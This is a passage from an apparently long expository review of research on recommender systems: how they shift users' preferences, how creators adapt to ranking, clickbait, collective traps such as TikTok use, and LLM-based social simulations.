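They tested the idea on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Each user's preferences were represented by a direction on a circle, starting at around 130 degrees. Users valued an item more the closer it was to their direction, and they usually chose items they valued. Over time, their preferences shifted towards ones that would be easier to satisfy with the items they expected the system to show. The researchers also made users more predictable in some parts of the circle than in others. Predictable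 users are easier to engage, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users' preferences towards those parts.

The penalty relied on two sets of trusted preferences. The first was what the user wanted at the start. The second was what they would have come to want if the system had shown them items at random, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The penalised system's objective gave equal weight to satisfying each of these sets and the user's current preferences.

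The table shows the average total over ten steps for 1,000 simulated users. "Oracle training" means the systems learned by interacting with the simulated users themselves. The short-sighted systems maximised each step separately, while the long-term ones used reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, to plan for the whole sequence.

| System, with oracle training | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
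|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term system without a penalty was the best at satisfying users' preferences at each moment. It did so by moving nearly all users to the same part of the circle. Judged by users' initial preferences, its recommendations were worthless, scoring −0.08. Adding the penalty raised that score to 6.21.

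Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this slight, but few companies would accept it willingly. It is also unsurprising that the penalised system scored highest in the last column, because it was optimised for that sum. It satisfied users' starting preferences better than their current ones, which suggests that it was holding some users to tastes they had begun to outgrow. The researchers acknowledge that a system should not try to keep preferences static.

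A real platform would not know its users' preferences, so the researchers repeated the test with a model of users learned only from records of what the system had shown and what people had chosen. The results were similar. The penalised long-term system scored 5.48 by current preferences and 5.61 by initial ones, while the unpenalised one scored 6.40 and −1.24. The learned model gave overly favourable estimates of the unpenalised systems' effects, but it still ranked those systems below the penalised ones.

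This shows that the method can work when the incentive to shift preferences is strong, as the researchers designed it to be. They also assumed that the platform knows roughly how preferences lead to choices. Deciding what counts as a trusted change would be harder with real people. Random recommendations are an odd baseline, since someone who received them for a month might lose interest in the whole subject.

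### Short-sighted systems can still change tastes

The short-sighted system in the simulation did not take future results into account, so it was not designed to change users for a later benefit. It still moved them in the same direction as the long-term system, though less far. Judged by users' initial preferences, its recommendations were worth only 1.99. The shift occurred because users' tastes adapted to what the system showed, it responded to their new tastes, and the process repeated. The narrowing that Jiang and colleagues simulated arises in much the same way.

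*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a bandit algorithm that, like many recommenders, assumes users' tastes are fixed. In the paper's model, tastes move towards whatever the algorithm recommends. Under certain conditions the algorithm still learns what people like, so its designers might not notice a problem. The amount of exploration affects users' eventual preferences, and an algorithm that mostly repeats successful recommendations can polarise those preferences. Besides correcting bad estimates, exploration therefore helps by exposing people to more than the items the algorithm currently rates highest.

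A designer could penalise the drift directly. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) model a platform that rewards agreement between people's opinions and its recommendations, but penalises extreme opinions and departures from what people would have thought without it. It also pays a cost for pushing its recommendations too strongly. In the simplest case, where each weight is the same for every user and topic, opinions are certain to settle down if:

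penalty on extreme opinions + penalty on departures > (weight on engagement)² / (4 × cost of exposure)

If the cost of exposure is 1 and the weight on engagement is 2, the two penalties must add up to more than 1. Doubling the weight on engagement raises this threshold to 4. If a platform gradually gives engagement more weight, a penalty that was once large enough could therefore become too small. When engagement is weighted too heavily, opinions in the model can become more extreme without limit. Real opinions can't, so the result is best read as a warning that the target is badly designed rather than as a forecast.

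### Harmless recommendations that lead to harmful content

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that a platform's recommendations can lead people to harmful content on other sites even if the platform removes everything harmful from its own pool. Several of the researchers work at Meta.

In their model, a user either clicks on one of the platform's recommendations or goes and picks something from everything available online, some of which is harmful. The platform wants many clicks and little harm, so it maximises:

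probability of a click − λ × probability of choosing something harmful

Chee and colleagues prove that if tastes are fixed, the platform should always recommend whatever the user is most likely to click, regardless of the weight λ given to harm. Someone who accepts a recommendation is not looking elsewhere, so more clicks also mean less harm.

This is no longer true when people's tastes move towards what they watch. Imagine a platform choosing between a violent but acceptable action film, which the user would click on 80% of the time, and a comedy they would click on 70% of the time. When they look elsewhere, 10% of what they pick is harmful. Set λ at 10. With fixed tastes, the action film is better on both counts, as the first two rows show. Now suppose that a diet of action films raises the harmful share of what the user picks elsewhere to 40%, while comedies lower it to 5%. (The click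 rates would change too, but the example keeps them the same for simplicity.)

| Recommendation | Clicks | Harmful share elsewhere | Probability of harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action film, fixed tastes | 80% | 10% | 2% | 0.60 |
| Comedy, fixed tastes | 70% | 10% | 3% | 0.40 |
| Action film, changed tastes | 80% | 40% | 8% | 0.00 |
| Comedy, changed tastes | 70% | 5% | 1.5% | 0.55 |

An engineer might try to allow for this by repeatedly finding the best recommendation for the user's present tastes, then working out where those tastes will settle. Chee and colleagues prove that this can give arbitrarily bad results. Each time the procedure chooses a recommendation, it treats tastes as fixed, so it picks the most clickable item and λ has no effect. In the example, it would choose the action film every time, even if the designer cared almost exclusively about avoiding harm. The platform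 has to consider the recommendation and its effect on tastes together.

They tested a method that does this on profiles built from MovieLens ratings, counting a film as harmful if it had the worst rating in any category of IMDb's parental guide, such as violence or profanity. For science fiction films, a system that assumed fixed tastes had a click rate of 75% and a 5.4% probability of harm, while the new method had a click rate of 81% and a 3.7% probability of harm. The new method made much less difference for fantasy films, where the alternating procedure did about as well.

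The ratings were real, but the researchers chose how quickly tastes would change. At each step, the latest harmless film made up half of the user's new profile, which seems far too much for one film. A film with severe profanity is also very different from the extremist or self-harm content people worry about. The theorems do not depend on either choice. They show that a platform can still harm users if it ignores how their tastes change, even with a perfect filter and a target that explicitly counts harm.

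### Attitudes, follow lists and tastes

These models assume that recommendations change what people want. To test this on real platforms, it helps to separate three kinds of change that are easy to confuse. Someone who sees many posts about crime may come to support more police funding, which is a change of attitude. They may follow a commentator who writes about crime, which changes their follow list and therefore their later feed. Or they may come to enjoy crime stories more than the gardening videos they used to prefer. Only the last is the change of taste that the models assume, and it can happen without the others.

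The strongest evidence of lasting effects comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 active X users in the United States to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm off for those users and switching it on for the rest.

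Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's attitudes to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. People's party allegiance, hostility towards the other party and well-being did not change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary that opinions on current issues may move faster than political identity.

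The algorithm also changed whom people followed. Of those who switched to it, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. These follows affected what people saw even without the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to look at the chronological feeds of a smaller group, where the algorithm does not select the posts. People who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts in these feeds.

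Switching the algorithm off did not reverse any of these effects. People who lost the algorithmic feed followed the same kinds of accounts as people who kept it, and held similar opinions. Gauthier and colleagues infer that the algorithm's effects persist because people keep following the accounts they discovered through it. This could also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes.

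The inference is reasonable, but it relies on comparing two groups, because nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who had kept the default. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but the researchers accept that unrecorded ones, such as a desire for control, could still explain part of the asymmetry. The results for switching the algorithm on also come from only 1,206 people, and those about follow lists come from 556 of them.

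None of this shows that people's tastes changed. Some participants may always have liked conservative commentary but not known which accounts to follow. The algorithm would then have helped them find what they wanted, much as exploration helps a user whose recommender has underestimated category A. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more than those who stayed on the chronological feed, but they also saw different posts, so their higher usage doesn't show that they came to value the same posts differently.

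### Half an hour of slanted videos

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *PNAS*, reports much weaker effects on attitudes from four experiments on video recommendations, with 8,883 participants in total. The researchers built an imitation of YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants chose each next video from four suggestions. For some participants, two suggestions agreed with the video they had just watched and two disagreed. For others, three agreed and one disagreed. Participants watched up to five videos, for about 23 minutes on average. The fourth experiment used increasingly extreme videos.

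The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who received balanced suggestions. But Liu and colleagues calculate that people picking at random would have differed by about as much, because the slanted menu had fewer liberal videos. A recommender can therefore change what someone watches a great deal without changing their taste.

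Attitudes hardly changed. Most estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. Moderates' opinions shifted somewhat toward the side the videos took, but it made no detectable difference whether the videos became more extreme as the sequence went on.

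These results are strong evidence against the idea that a recommender can quickly radicalise large numbers of people on a familiar issue. However, Liu and colleagues note that they cannot rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. The effects on X seem to have lasted because users' lists of followed accounts carried the slant into later sessions. The imitation site had no such list, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

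Both also leave the models' central assumption largely untested. A direct test would randomly assign people to different recommenders for several months, then show everyone the same items and ask how much they valued each one. If the groups' ratings differed, and still differed after everyone had used the same feed for some weeks, the recommenders would have changed people's tastes. At least one of the recommenders would have to rank items by how much users say they value them for the test to show whether an aligned objective makes such changes more or less likely.

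## When creators adapt to the recommender

A recommender could affect users' welfare by changing what content is available, even if users' tastes never changed. Creators usually want an audience, and the recommender largely determines how big it is. If the recommender gives every user the best item available, creators may respond in ways that leave some users with nothing good to choose from.

Suppose seven users like only topic A and three like only topic B. Two equally good creators each pick one topic and want to reach as many interested users as possible. The platform shows every user the item they would like best, and divides users evenly between creators who cover the same topic.

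| Topics chosen | First creator reaches | Second creator reaches | Users who get something they like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| A and B | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| B and B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

If both creators make A, one who switched to B would reach 3 users instead of 3.5, so neither switches. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. It is the only one, since in each of the other two rows a creator would gain by switching. Three users get nothing they like, although the platform shows everyone the best item that exists. The platform's regret is zero because regret compares its choices only with existing items.

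Suppose the platform counts each B user as 1.2 users when it rewards creators, for example by paying 20% more for their views. Switching to B is then worth 3.6, so one creator switches and all ten users get something they like. Any weight between about 1.17 and 4.67 has this effect. Above 4.67, both creators make B and the seven A users get nothing they like.

The problem shrinks as the number of creators grows. If three creators all made A, each would reach 2.33 users, and one would switch to B without any encouragement. In general, when n creators all serve the majority, one gains by switching if the minority is more than 1/(n + 1) of all users. With 1,000 creators, this threshold is about 0.1%. On a large platform, this simple version of the problem threatens only very small groups, unless something stops creators from switching.

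Creators can also leave. Boutilier and colleagues give an example with two creators and eight users, five of whom are better matched with the first creator and three with the second. A creator who reaches fewer than four users leaves. If the platform gives everyone their best match, the second creator leaves, and three users are left with a creator who suits them less well. But one of the five likes both creators almost equally, and if the platform sends that user to the second creator, both creators stay.

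Suppose, for illustration, that each user gets a utility of 10 from their preferred creator and 2 from the other, except the undecided user, who gets 10 and 9. Giving everyone their best match produces a total utility of 80 in the first period and 56 in every later one. The alternative produces 79 in every period. Even if the platform counted later periods in its target, it would also have to predict what creators will do, and it could not do that from even a perfect measure of how much each user likes each item.

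### Creators who cannot see the whole audience

*User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studies a larger game of this kind. As in the model of the ideal recommender, users and items are points in a space, and relevance measures how well they match. The platform retrieves the most relevant items for each user and shows one of them, chosen at random with higher probability for more relevant items. A creator's reward from a user is the item's relevance multiplied by the probability that the platform shows it. User welfare is the average relevance of the items users see.

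The researchers blame poor outcomes mainly on an information gap. The platform has a good idea of what all its users want, while creators see only how their own content performs. Creators in the model therefore work by trial and error, making a small change in a random direction and keeping it if their reward does not fall. This can leave them stuck where no small change would increase their reward, even if a large one would.

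In the paper's example, one user sits at the centre of a map and four others sit one unit away to the north, south, east and west. An item's value to a user is 2 minus its distance from that user. Welfare is highest when each of the five creators serves a different user. That arrangement is also an equilibrium, but in the simulation the creators never reached it. Two stayed with the central user, two served one outer user each, and the fifth hovered between the remaining two. An item halfway between those two would be worth about 1.3 to each of them, instead of 2. When the platform halved the reward for serving the central user, two creators moved out to the neglected users.

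Having enough creators therefore doesn't guarantee that every group is served. But the example probably overstates how strongly creators are drawn to the centre, because its platform chooses almost at random among the three most relevant items. This rewards a central position more than always showing the most relevant item would.

The proposed remedy adjusts each user's weight repeatedly according to how well they are doing:

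new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−α × average utility)

In the ten-user example above, with α at 0.5, A users have a utility of 1 and B users have 0 while both creators make A, so after one update each B user counts as much as 1.65 A users. One creator then switches to B, both groups have a utility of 1, and the ratio stops changing. If creators were slow to react, the ratio would reach 7.4 after four updates, and both creators would move to B. Yao and colleagues cap the weights, which limits this overshooting but does not rule it out. They prove that a small update raises welfare when there are enough creators and different groups' tastes do not overlap at all. For more realistic cases, they rely on simulations.

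A platform can apply the weights by paying creators more for serving neglected users. It can also retrieve more candidate items for those users, so more creators discover that audience. In one simulation, 200 creators all started near the largest group in a population of 2,000. Without intervention, welfare soon levelled off, but with either method it later began to rise again. Paying creators more helped small groups but slightly hurt large ones, while retrieving more items raised the average utility of every group.

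### A three-week test on a live platform

The researchers then tested wider retrieval on a large short-video platform. The treatment and control arms each had 3% of creators and 3% of users, and users saw only videos from creators in their own arm. Creators' reactions to the treatment therefore affected only users in the treatment arm. The platform normally matched each user only with the 1% of new videos most relevant to them, and the treatment relaxed this limit for user groups with high weights.

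The test measured welfare by likes per view, which rose by 1.13%. The gain was 0.43% for the largest user groups and 1.36% for the smallest. People also watched videos on 0.71% more topics. The number of creators with more than 1,000 followers who were active each day averaged 0.17% more than in the control arm. It was 0.2% lower in the first week but 0.48% higher in the third. For smaller creators, the average increase was 0.06%.

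Yao and colleagues read these gains as a sign that many creators made more content for niche groups. But the treatment also changed what users saw from the first day, so likes may have risen simply because users had a wider choice of new videos. They also report a correlation of 0.2 between how often the platform shows a topic and how much creators make about it, but a popular topic would attract both views and creators anyway. Since a like is a form of engagement, the test shows at most that users reacted more favourably.

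### Better matching and smaller supply

Creators also decide how much to make. In *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) assume that each creator keeps to one niche and chooses only how many items to produce. The platform chooses how precisely to match items to users. At low precision, a creator's traffic depends mostly on how much they make, and at high precision it depends mostly on how well their content suits the user.

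The simplest case has one type of user and two creators, who each pay a cost c per video. If r is the share of traffic that goes to the better-matched creator, each creator makes r(1 − r)/c videos in equilibrium. More precise matching raises r. In the table, the user's total traffic is worth 1, a video costs 0.01, and the two creators' content is worth 0.9 and 0.5 to the user.

| Share of traffic to the better match | Average value of what the user sees | Videos made in total |
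|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 50 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 32 |
| 95% | 0.88 | 9.5 |

Precise matching gives both creators little reason to make more content, because the weaker one is unlikely to win traffic that way and the stronger one has little need to. The paper proves that when all users are of one type, satisfaction always rises with precision, but total output falls once precision is high enough. Simulations with 1,000 varied users and 200 creators showed the same trade-off.

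The paper treats satisfaction as short-term welfare and creators' output as a proxy for long-term welfare. The second choice is debatable. Fifty videos are better than ten if people would otherwise run out of things to watch, but the researchers acknowledge that very imprecise matching sets off a "productivity arms race", which makes creators work harder and may do little for anyone. The model does show that a platform can reduce its own supply of content by serving current users well.

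### Estimates that suit a fixed catalogue

A platform must also decide how far to trust its data about each user. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2025) studies regularisation, a standard technique that shrinks estimates towards zero, most strongly where data is scarce. Regularisation makes estimates less sensitive to noise (lower variance) but pushes them systematically in one direction (higher bias).

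In their simplest model, content is either "trend" or "niche". If the platform has a user's ratings for N items of one kind, regularisation multiplies its estimate of their taste for that kind by N/(N + λ), where λ is the strength of the regularisation. With nine trend items, one niche item and λ = 1, the trend estimate is multiplied by 0.9 and the niche estimate by 0.5. A user whose true tastes are 0.6 for trend and 0.8 for niche then gets estimates of 0.54 and 0.40, and so appears to prefer trend content.

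When the catalogue is fixed, the platform only needs to identify which kind of content a user prefers. Regularisation doesn't harm users who prefer trend content, and it helps stop noise from hiding that preference. But creators who want to be recommended will make content to fit the platform's estimate, including mixtures of the two kinds, so the bias ends up in the content. The table shows two users' utility under this model, ignoring noise. Utility measures how well the content fits the user's true tastes, with a maximum of 1.

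| λ | Trend fan (0.8, 0.6), fixed content | Trend fan, creators respond | Niche fan (0.6, 0.8), fixed content | Niche fan, creators respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Both users do better here when creators respond. But the platform may choose a harmful λ if it tests the value on existing content. For a trend fan, λ = 10 would look harmless in that test but leave them 0.12 worse off once creators have adjusted.

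Wang and colleagues prove that, for trend fans on a platform with many items and enough noise, the λ that maximises welfare is lower when creators respond to the recommender. For niche fans, it is low whether or not creators respond. In simulations based on MovieLens ratings, the best λ was 0.8 with fixed content and between 0.2 and 0.4 with responsive creators. Both values maximise the same measure of user welfare, so the difference comes from ignoring creators' responses rather than from mistaking accurate prediction for welfare.

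### Clickbait and quality together

Creators can also change how they present their content. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, examine a platform that ranks by engagement, so its target is not aligned. Each creator chooses how much to invest in quality and how far to use tricks such as sensational headlines. Tricks are the cheaper way to raise engagement, but users dislike them:

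engagement = quality + tricks

user's utility = baseline + quality − tricks/tolerance

The platform shows the most engaging item that gives the user a utility of at least zero, because users reject anything worse. If the baseline and tolerance are both 1, users will accept an item with one unit of tricks and no quality, but an item with three units of tricks needs two units of quality. Creators who want to use more tricks therefore have to offer more quality.

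When users are identical and tricks take no effort, creators add tricks until users' utility falls to zero. If the platform recommended items at random, creators would have no reason to invest in tricks or quality, and users would get the baseline utility of 1. The paper proves that engagement ranking gives identical users less utility than random recommendations whenever the baseline is above zero.

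Engagement ranking does better than this suggests in two cases. When users are identical and tricks take creators no effort, people consume as much quality on average as they would if the platform ranked by quality alone. When there are two kinds of user with moderately different tolerance for tricks, engagement ranking can give users more utility than random recommendations do, likely because content that is barely acceptable to the less tolerant users gives the others a net benefit. If the two kinds differ too much, random recommendations can again give users more utility.

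Immorlica and colleagues also prove that when tricks become harder, identical users consume less quality, because creators put more of their effort into tricks. They suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would make tricks easier. This is a weak argument for publication if the aim is user welfare, because in the model quality is highest when tricks take no effort, and users then get zero utility.

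The paper offers some evidence from Twitter, using survey data that Milli and colleagues collected. Posts whose authors seemed angrier tended to have more likes, though the correlations were small (0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one). The analysis also uses likes to represent quality and anger to represent tricks, but people may like a post because it expresses anger.

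An aligned target would help with this problem, because a platform that could observe quality and rank by it would give creators no reason to use tricks. The platform might even gain engagement, since the paper proves that ranking by quality can increase it when users' tolerance varies widely.

### Creators who choose their own click rates

Knowing every item's quality is not always enough, however. In the model of Dai and colleagues, each item has a fixed feedback rate. Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, let creators set their own click rate, s, through titles and thumbnails. An item's value after the click, v, is fixed, and creators want as many clicks as possible. The platform wants clicks on valuable items but dislikes misleading descriptions. One of the paper's examples gives it this utility:

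platform's utility = sv − 5(s − v)²

For an item with v = 0.8, the platform does best when s is 0.88, which gives the platform 0.672. The creator would prefer s = 1, which gives the platform 0.6.

Suppose the platform knows every value and click rate and always shows the item with the highest utility. If the next-best item has a value of 0.7, the platform can get a utility of at most about 0.51 from it. The leading creator can therefore set s to 1 and still win every time. The platform loses 0.072 per showing, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds even though it has nothing left to learn. The paper proves that this happens whenever exaggeration lowers the platform's utility and the best item has a clear lead. A closer rival limits how much the leading creator can exaggerate. If the next-best item had a value of 0.79, the leading creator could raise s only to about 0.94,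 and the loss would fall to 0.017 per showing.

The researchers propose an algorithm that permanently drops a creator once the data show that their click rate does not fit their item's value. The threat of exclusion gives creators a reason to be honest, and regret then grows only roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. In simulations, four creators started with a click rate of 1 and adjusted it by trial and error. Their rates moved towards those the platform wanted, with the best creator coming closest, whereas under a standard bandit algorithm they all stayed near 1.

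Kleine Buening and colleagues measure welfare by the platform's utility, which reflects users' interests only if v captures what users get from an item. Permanent exclusion also seems too harsh for a real platform, since a creator might choose a misleading thumbnail by mistake. An excluded creator could also open another account.

### How real creators respond

Field experiments indicate that exposure affects how much creators produce. Hu, Huang and Zhang ran two on a leading short-video platform, and creators who received extra exposure made significantly more videos with no loss of quality, according to Yao and colleagues' paper on creators' output. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues stopped a large video platform from recommending some of its most popular creators to a random group of users. They found, according to the same paper, that recommending by popularity increases viewing but can reduce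 production. In the live test of wider retrieval, the response was small, with less than 0.5% more of the popular creators active by the third week.

The argument about neglected groups also depends on creators changing what they make. Complaints from political parties and BuzzFeed about Facebook's 2018 ranking suggest that some creators do, but those complaining had a stake in the ranking, and their complaints were more about tone than topic.

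The models differ in how easily creators can change. In Wang and colleagues' model, creators can make anything without penalty. In the reweighting model they can change only in small steps, and in the model of output they can't change topic. The models also differ in what creators know. Creators know the platform's algorithm in advance in the model where they choose their click rates, but see only their own rewards in the reweighting model. Most real creators are probably closer to the latter, even on X, which publishes its weights.

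Most of the theorems also describe an equilibrium, which real creators may never reach. The reweighting paper notes that an equilibrium may not exist when a platform retrieves only the top few items, and platforms often change their rules before creators finish adjusting to the old ones. How hard it is to adjust probably matters most in practice. A cooking channel can try a more sensational thumbnail in an afternoon, but turning into a chess channel would take months and drive away most of its followers. Creators are therefore likely to start exaggerating soon after a ranking change that rewards it, while a neglected audience may wait much longer for someone to serve it.

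## When what suits each user harms users together

Users also affect how valuable a platform is to other users through what they post, whom they follow and whether they use it at all. Economists call these effects externalities. A recommender system can therefore do what is best for each user, given what everyone else is doing, and still leave all of them worse off.

Suppose a group of friends all use the same app, and each gets 1 unit of welfare from it. Anyone who quit while the others stayed would miss the jokes and invitations and get −3. If they all quit, they would see more of each other in person, and each would get 2.

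| | Everyone else stays | Everyone else leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A friend who stays gets | 1 | 0 |
| A friend who leaves gets | −3 | 2 |

Suppose the app's recommender can either show a friend new posts or suggest that they leave. Any one friend would lose 4 by leaving while the others are there, so the recommender shows new posts. This is the right choice for each friend individually, but they all end up with 1 when they could have had 2. Better information about their preferences would not help, because the recommender already has every number in the table.

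### A month without TikTok

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern among American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They define a product market trap as a situation in which people choose to use a product but would be better off if nobody did. In 2023, they asked users of TikTok or Instagram to put a price on three things:

- deactivating their own account for four weeks while everyone else carried on
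- doing the same after the researchers had offered all the other participating students at their university money to deactivate
- having the researchers deactivate the accounts of all participating students, including their own.

Participants made a series of choices between money and access. The rules gave them no reason to exaggerate, since anyone who asked for too much risked missing an offer they would have liked. For the collective shutdown, the researchers promised to pay the other students just enough to make up for losing their accounts, so that participants would consider only their own interests.

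| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they needed if others had been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who were worse off because the platform existed | 60% | 46% |

The $55 in the first row would conventionally be taken as the value of four weeks of TikTok to a typical user, but it includes the harm of being left out. In the example of the friends, each would need 4 to be the only one to leave but would pay 1 for everyone to leave, so being the only one without the app is 5 worse than nobody having it. Adding the same two amounts for TikTok puts this difference at $79.

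Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid even more to remove it, $65 on average. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked about navigation apps such as Google Maps, and users wanted those to exist. The negative values are therefore less likely to be due to the wording of the questions or a general dislike of technology.

Among users who said they would prefer a world without the platform, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, given by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. A third of these TikTok users mentioned addiction, which is a problem of self-control rather than an externality. Users also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. The median Instagram user valued the app's existence at about $10, so the trap seems to affect a large minority of Instagram users rather than most.

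### Whether to believe the prices

The collective shutdown never happened. The researchers had said it could go ahead at a university if they recruited two thirds of its students, but the survey company's panel included only about 7% of undergraduates at the colleges involved. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of reaching two thirds at 45% on average, so they seem to have taken the question seriously. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have come close to deception. One randomly chosen student would have decided for a whole university, so any one student's answer was unlikely to affect the outcome.

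The people who took part were probably keener than most users to get rid of the apps. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed.

Participants could give negative prices only for the collective shutdown, which might have artificially lowered that average. To check, the researchers assumed that everyone willing to quit alone for nothing would have paid $210 to do so. The average payment needed to quit alone was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

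Hypothetical questions are not clearly better than prices as a measure. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users preferred a world without the platform. Instagram looks like the worse trap by this measure, but TikTok does by the prices. The measures may disagree partly because a month without an app on one campus is very different from a world without it. Both suggest that many users are trapped, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how many in the wider population are.

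### A network of simulated users

An app could trap its users this way even without a recommender. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a social network of 500 users to find out how much ranking contributes to other collective harms. Each user was a language model playing a person whose biography came from a US election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

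About 92% of the simulated users' follows went to members of their own party. The most popular tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of posts received 90% of reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, though the correlation was only 0.11. Reposting helps explain these patterns, because a user who reposts an angry message is acting on their own taste but also exposes other people to its author, whom they may then follow.

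Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these patterns can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation, but their main simulation does not show this, because half of each ten-post timeline consisted of popular posts from people the user didn't follow. Only one of the six changes they tested, a chronological feed, removed the ranking by popularity.

| Change to the platform | Partisan clustering | Concentration of attention | Advantage of partisan users |
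|---|---|---|---|
| Show posts from strangers in order of time | No reduction | Fell sharply | Grew |
| Favour posts with few reposts | No measurable change | Fell somewhat | No measurable change |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Fell slightly | Rose slightly | Fell substantially |
| Hide repost and follower counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
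| Hide biographies | Little change | Rose slightly | Little change |

With the chronological feed, the most popular user had 56 followers on average instead of 203, and the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51. In this simulation, ranking by popularity caused much of the concentration of attention but was not needed for partisan clustering. The researchers made each change more extreme than a real platform could, so they regard the effects as upper limits.

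### Simulated people as evidence

The simulation did not measure welfare. Its users cannot enjoy or regret using a feed, and real people may be quite happy to follow their own side. Clustering and concentration might harm public debate, but showing that would require separate evidence.

The simulated users may also not behave like real ones. A language model told to play a Republican may follow other Republicans more consistently than an actual Republican would. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists amplified social biases and too little variety in behaviour among the known weaknesses of such models. Larooij and Törnberg themselves criticise the method in their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), because researchers often check only whether simulated posts look realistic, which is poor evidence of how people would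 respond to a new algorithm. Their own simulation produced similar patterns with two other language models, but all three could have the same bias.

A later study, *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026), found that adding news posts to feeds made simulated users engage with news more, as it had in an experiment on people. Adding two news posts to a feed of 40 raised news to 7.6% of all reactions, and moving those posts to the top raised it to 40.8%. The study had no human comparison for the effect of moving the posts, which was its largest, and it is hard to believe that real people would respond so strongly. Li and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, which seems reasonable.

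Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* reports that reordering real people's X feeds did reduce the feeds' polarising effect. This doesn't directly contradict the simulation, because a new ranking could make people less hostile without changing whom they follow.

### Recommender, network or product

The remedy for a collective harm depends on its source. If the harm comes from the recommender, a different ranking should remove it even when people keep the same contacts. If it comes from the network, changing the ranking won't remove it, because people sustain it through their own choices about whom to follow or which groups to join. If it comes from the product's existence, a person who leaves will still be harmed as long as their friends remain.

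*Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (Törnberg, 2025) gives a model in which harm comes from the network alone. In it, 100 people, each with one of two opinions, belong to 20 online communities. Each person occasionally compares opinions with ten others in their community and moves to a random new one if too few agree. Communities became almost uniform in opinion even when people left only if no more than one of the ten agreed with them. The chance of so little agreement in an evenly split community is about 1%, but each departure leaves the others on that side more outnumbered and so more likely to leave.

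Nobody in the model wants a uniform community, though people do have some preference for their own side, despite what the paper's title suggests. Törnberg argues that a recommender could help keep the community mixed by showing people more posts they agree with, so that they don't feel outnumbered and leave. The argument applies to forums and group chats. Törnberg does not expect the same cascade on a network such as X, because unfollowing someone there does not push that person's other followers to leave. The published version, *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (2026), adds evidence from one Reddit forum, where users whose language was further from the community's norm were more likely to leave.

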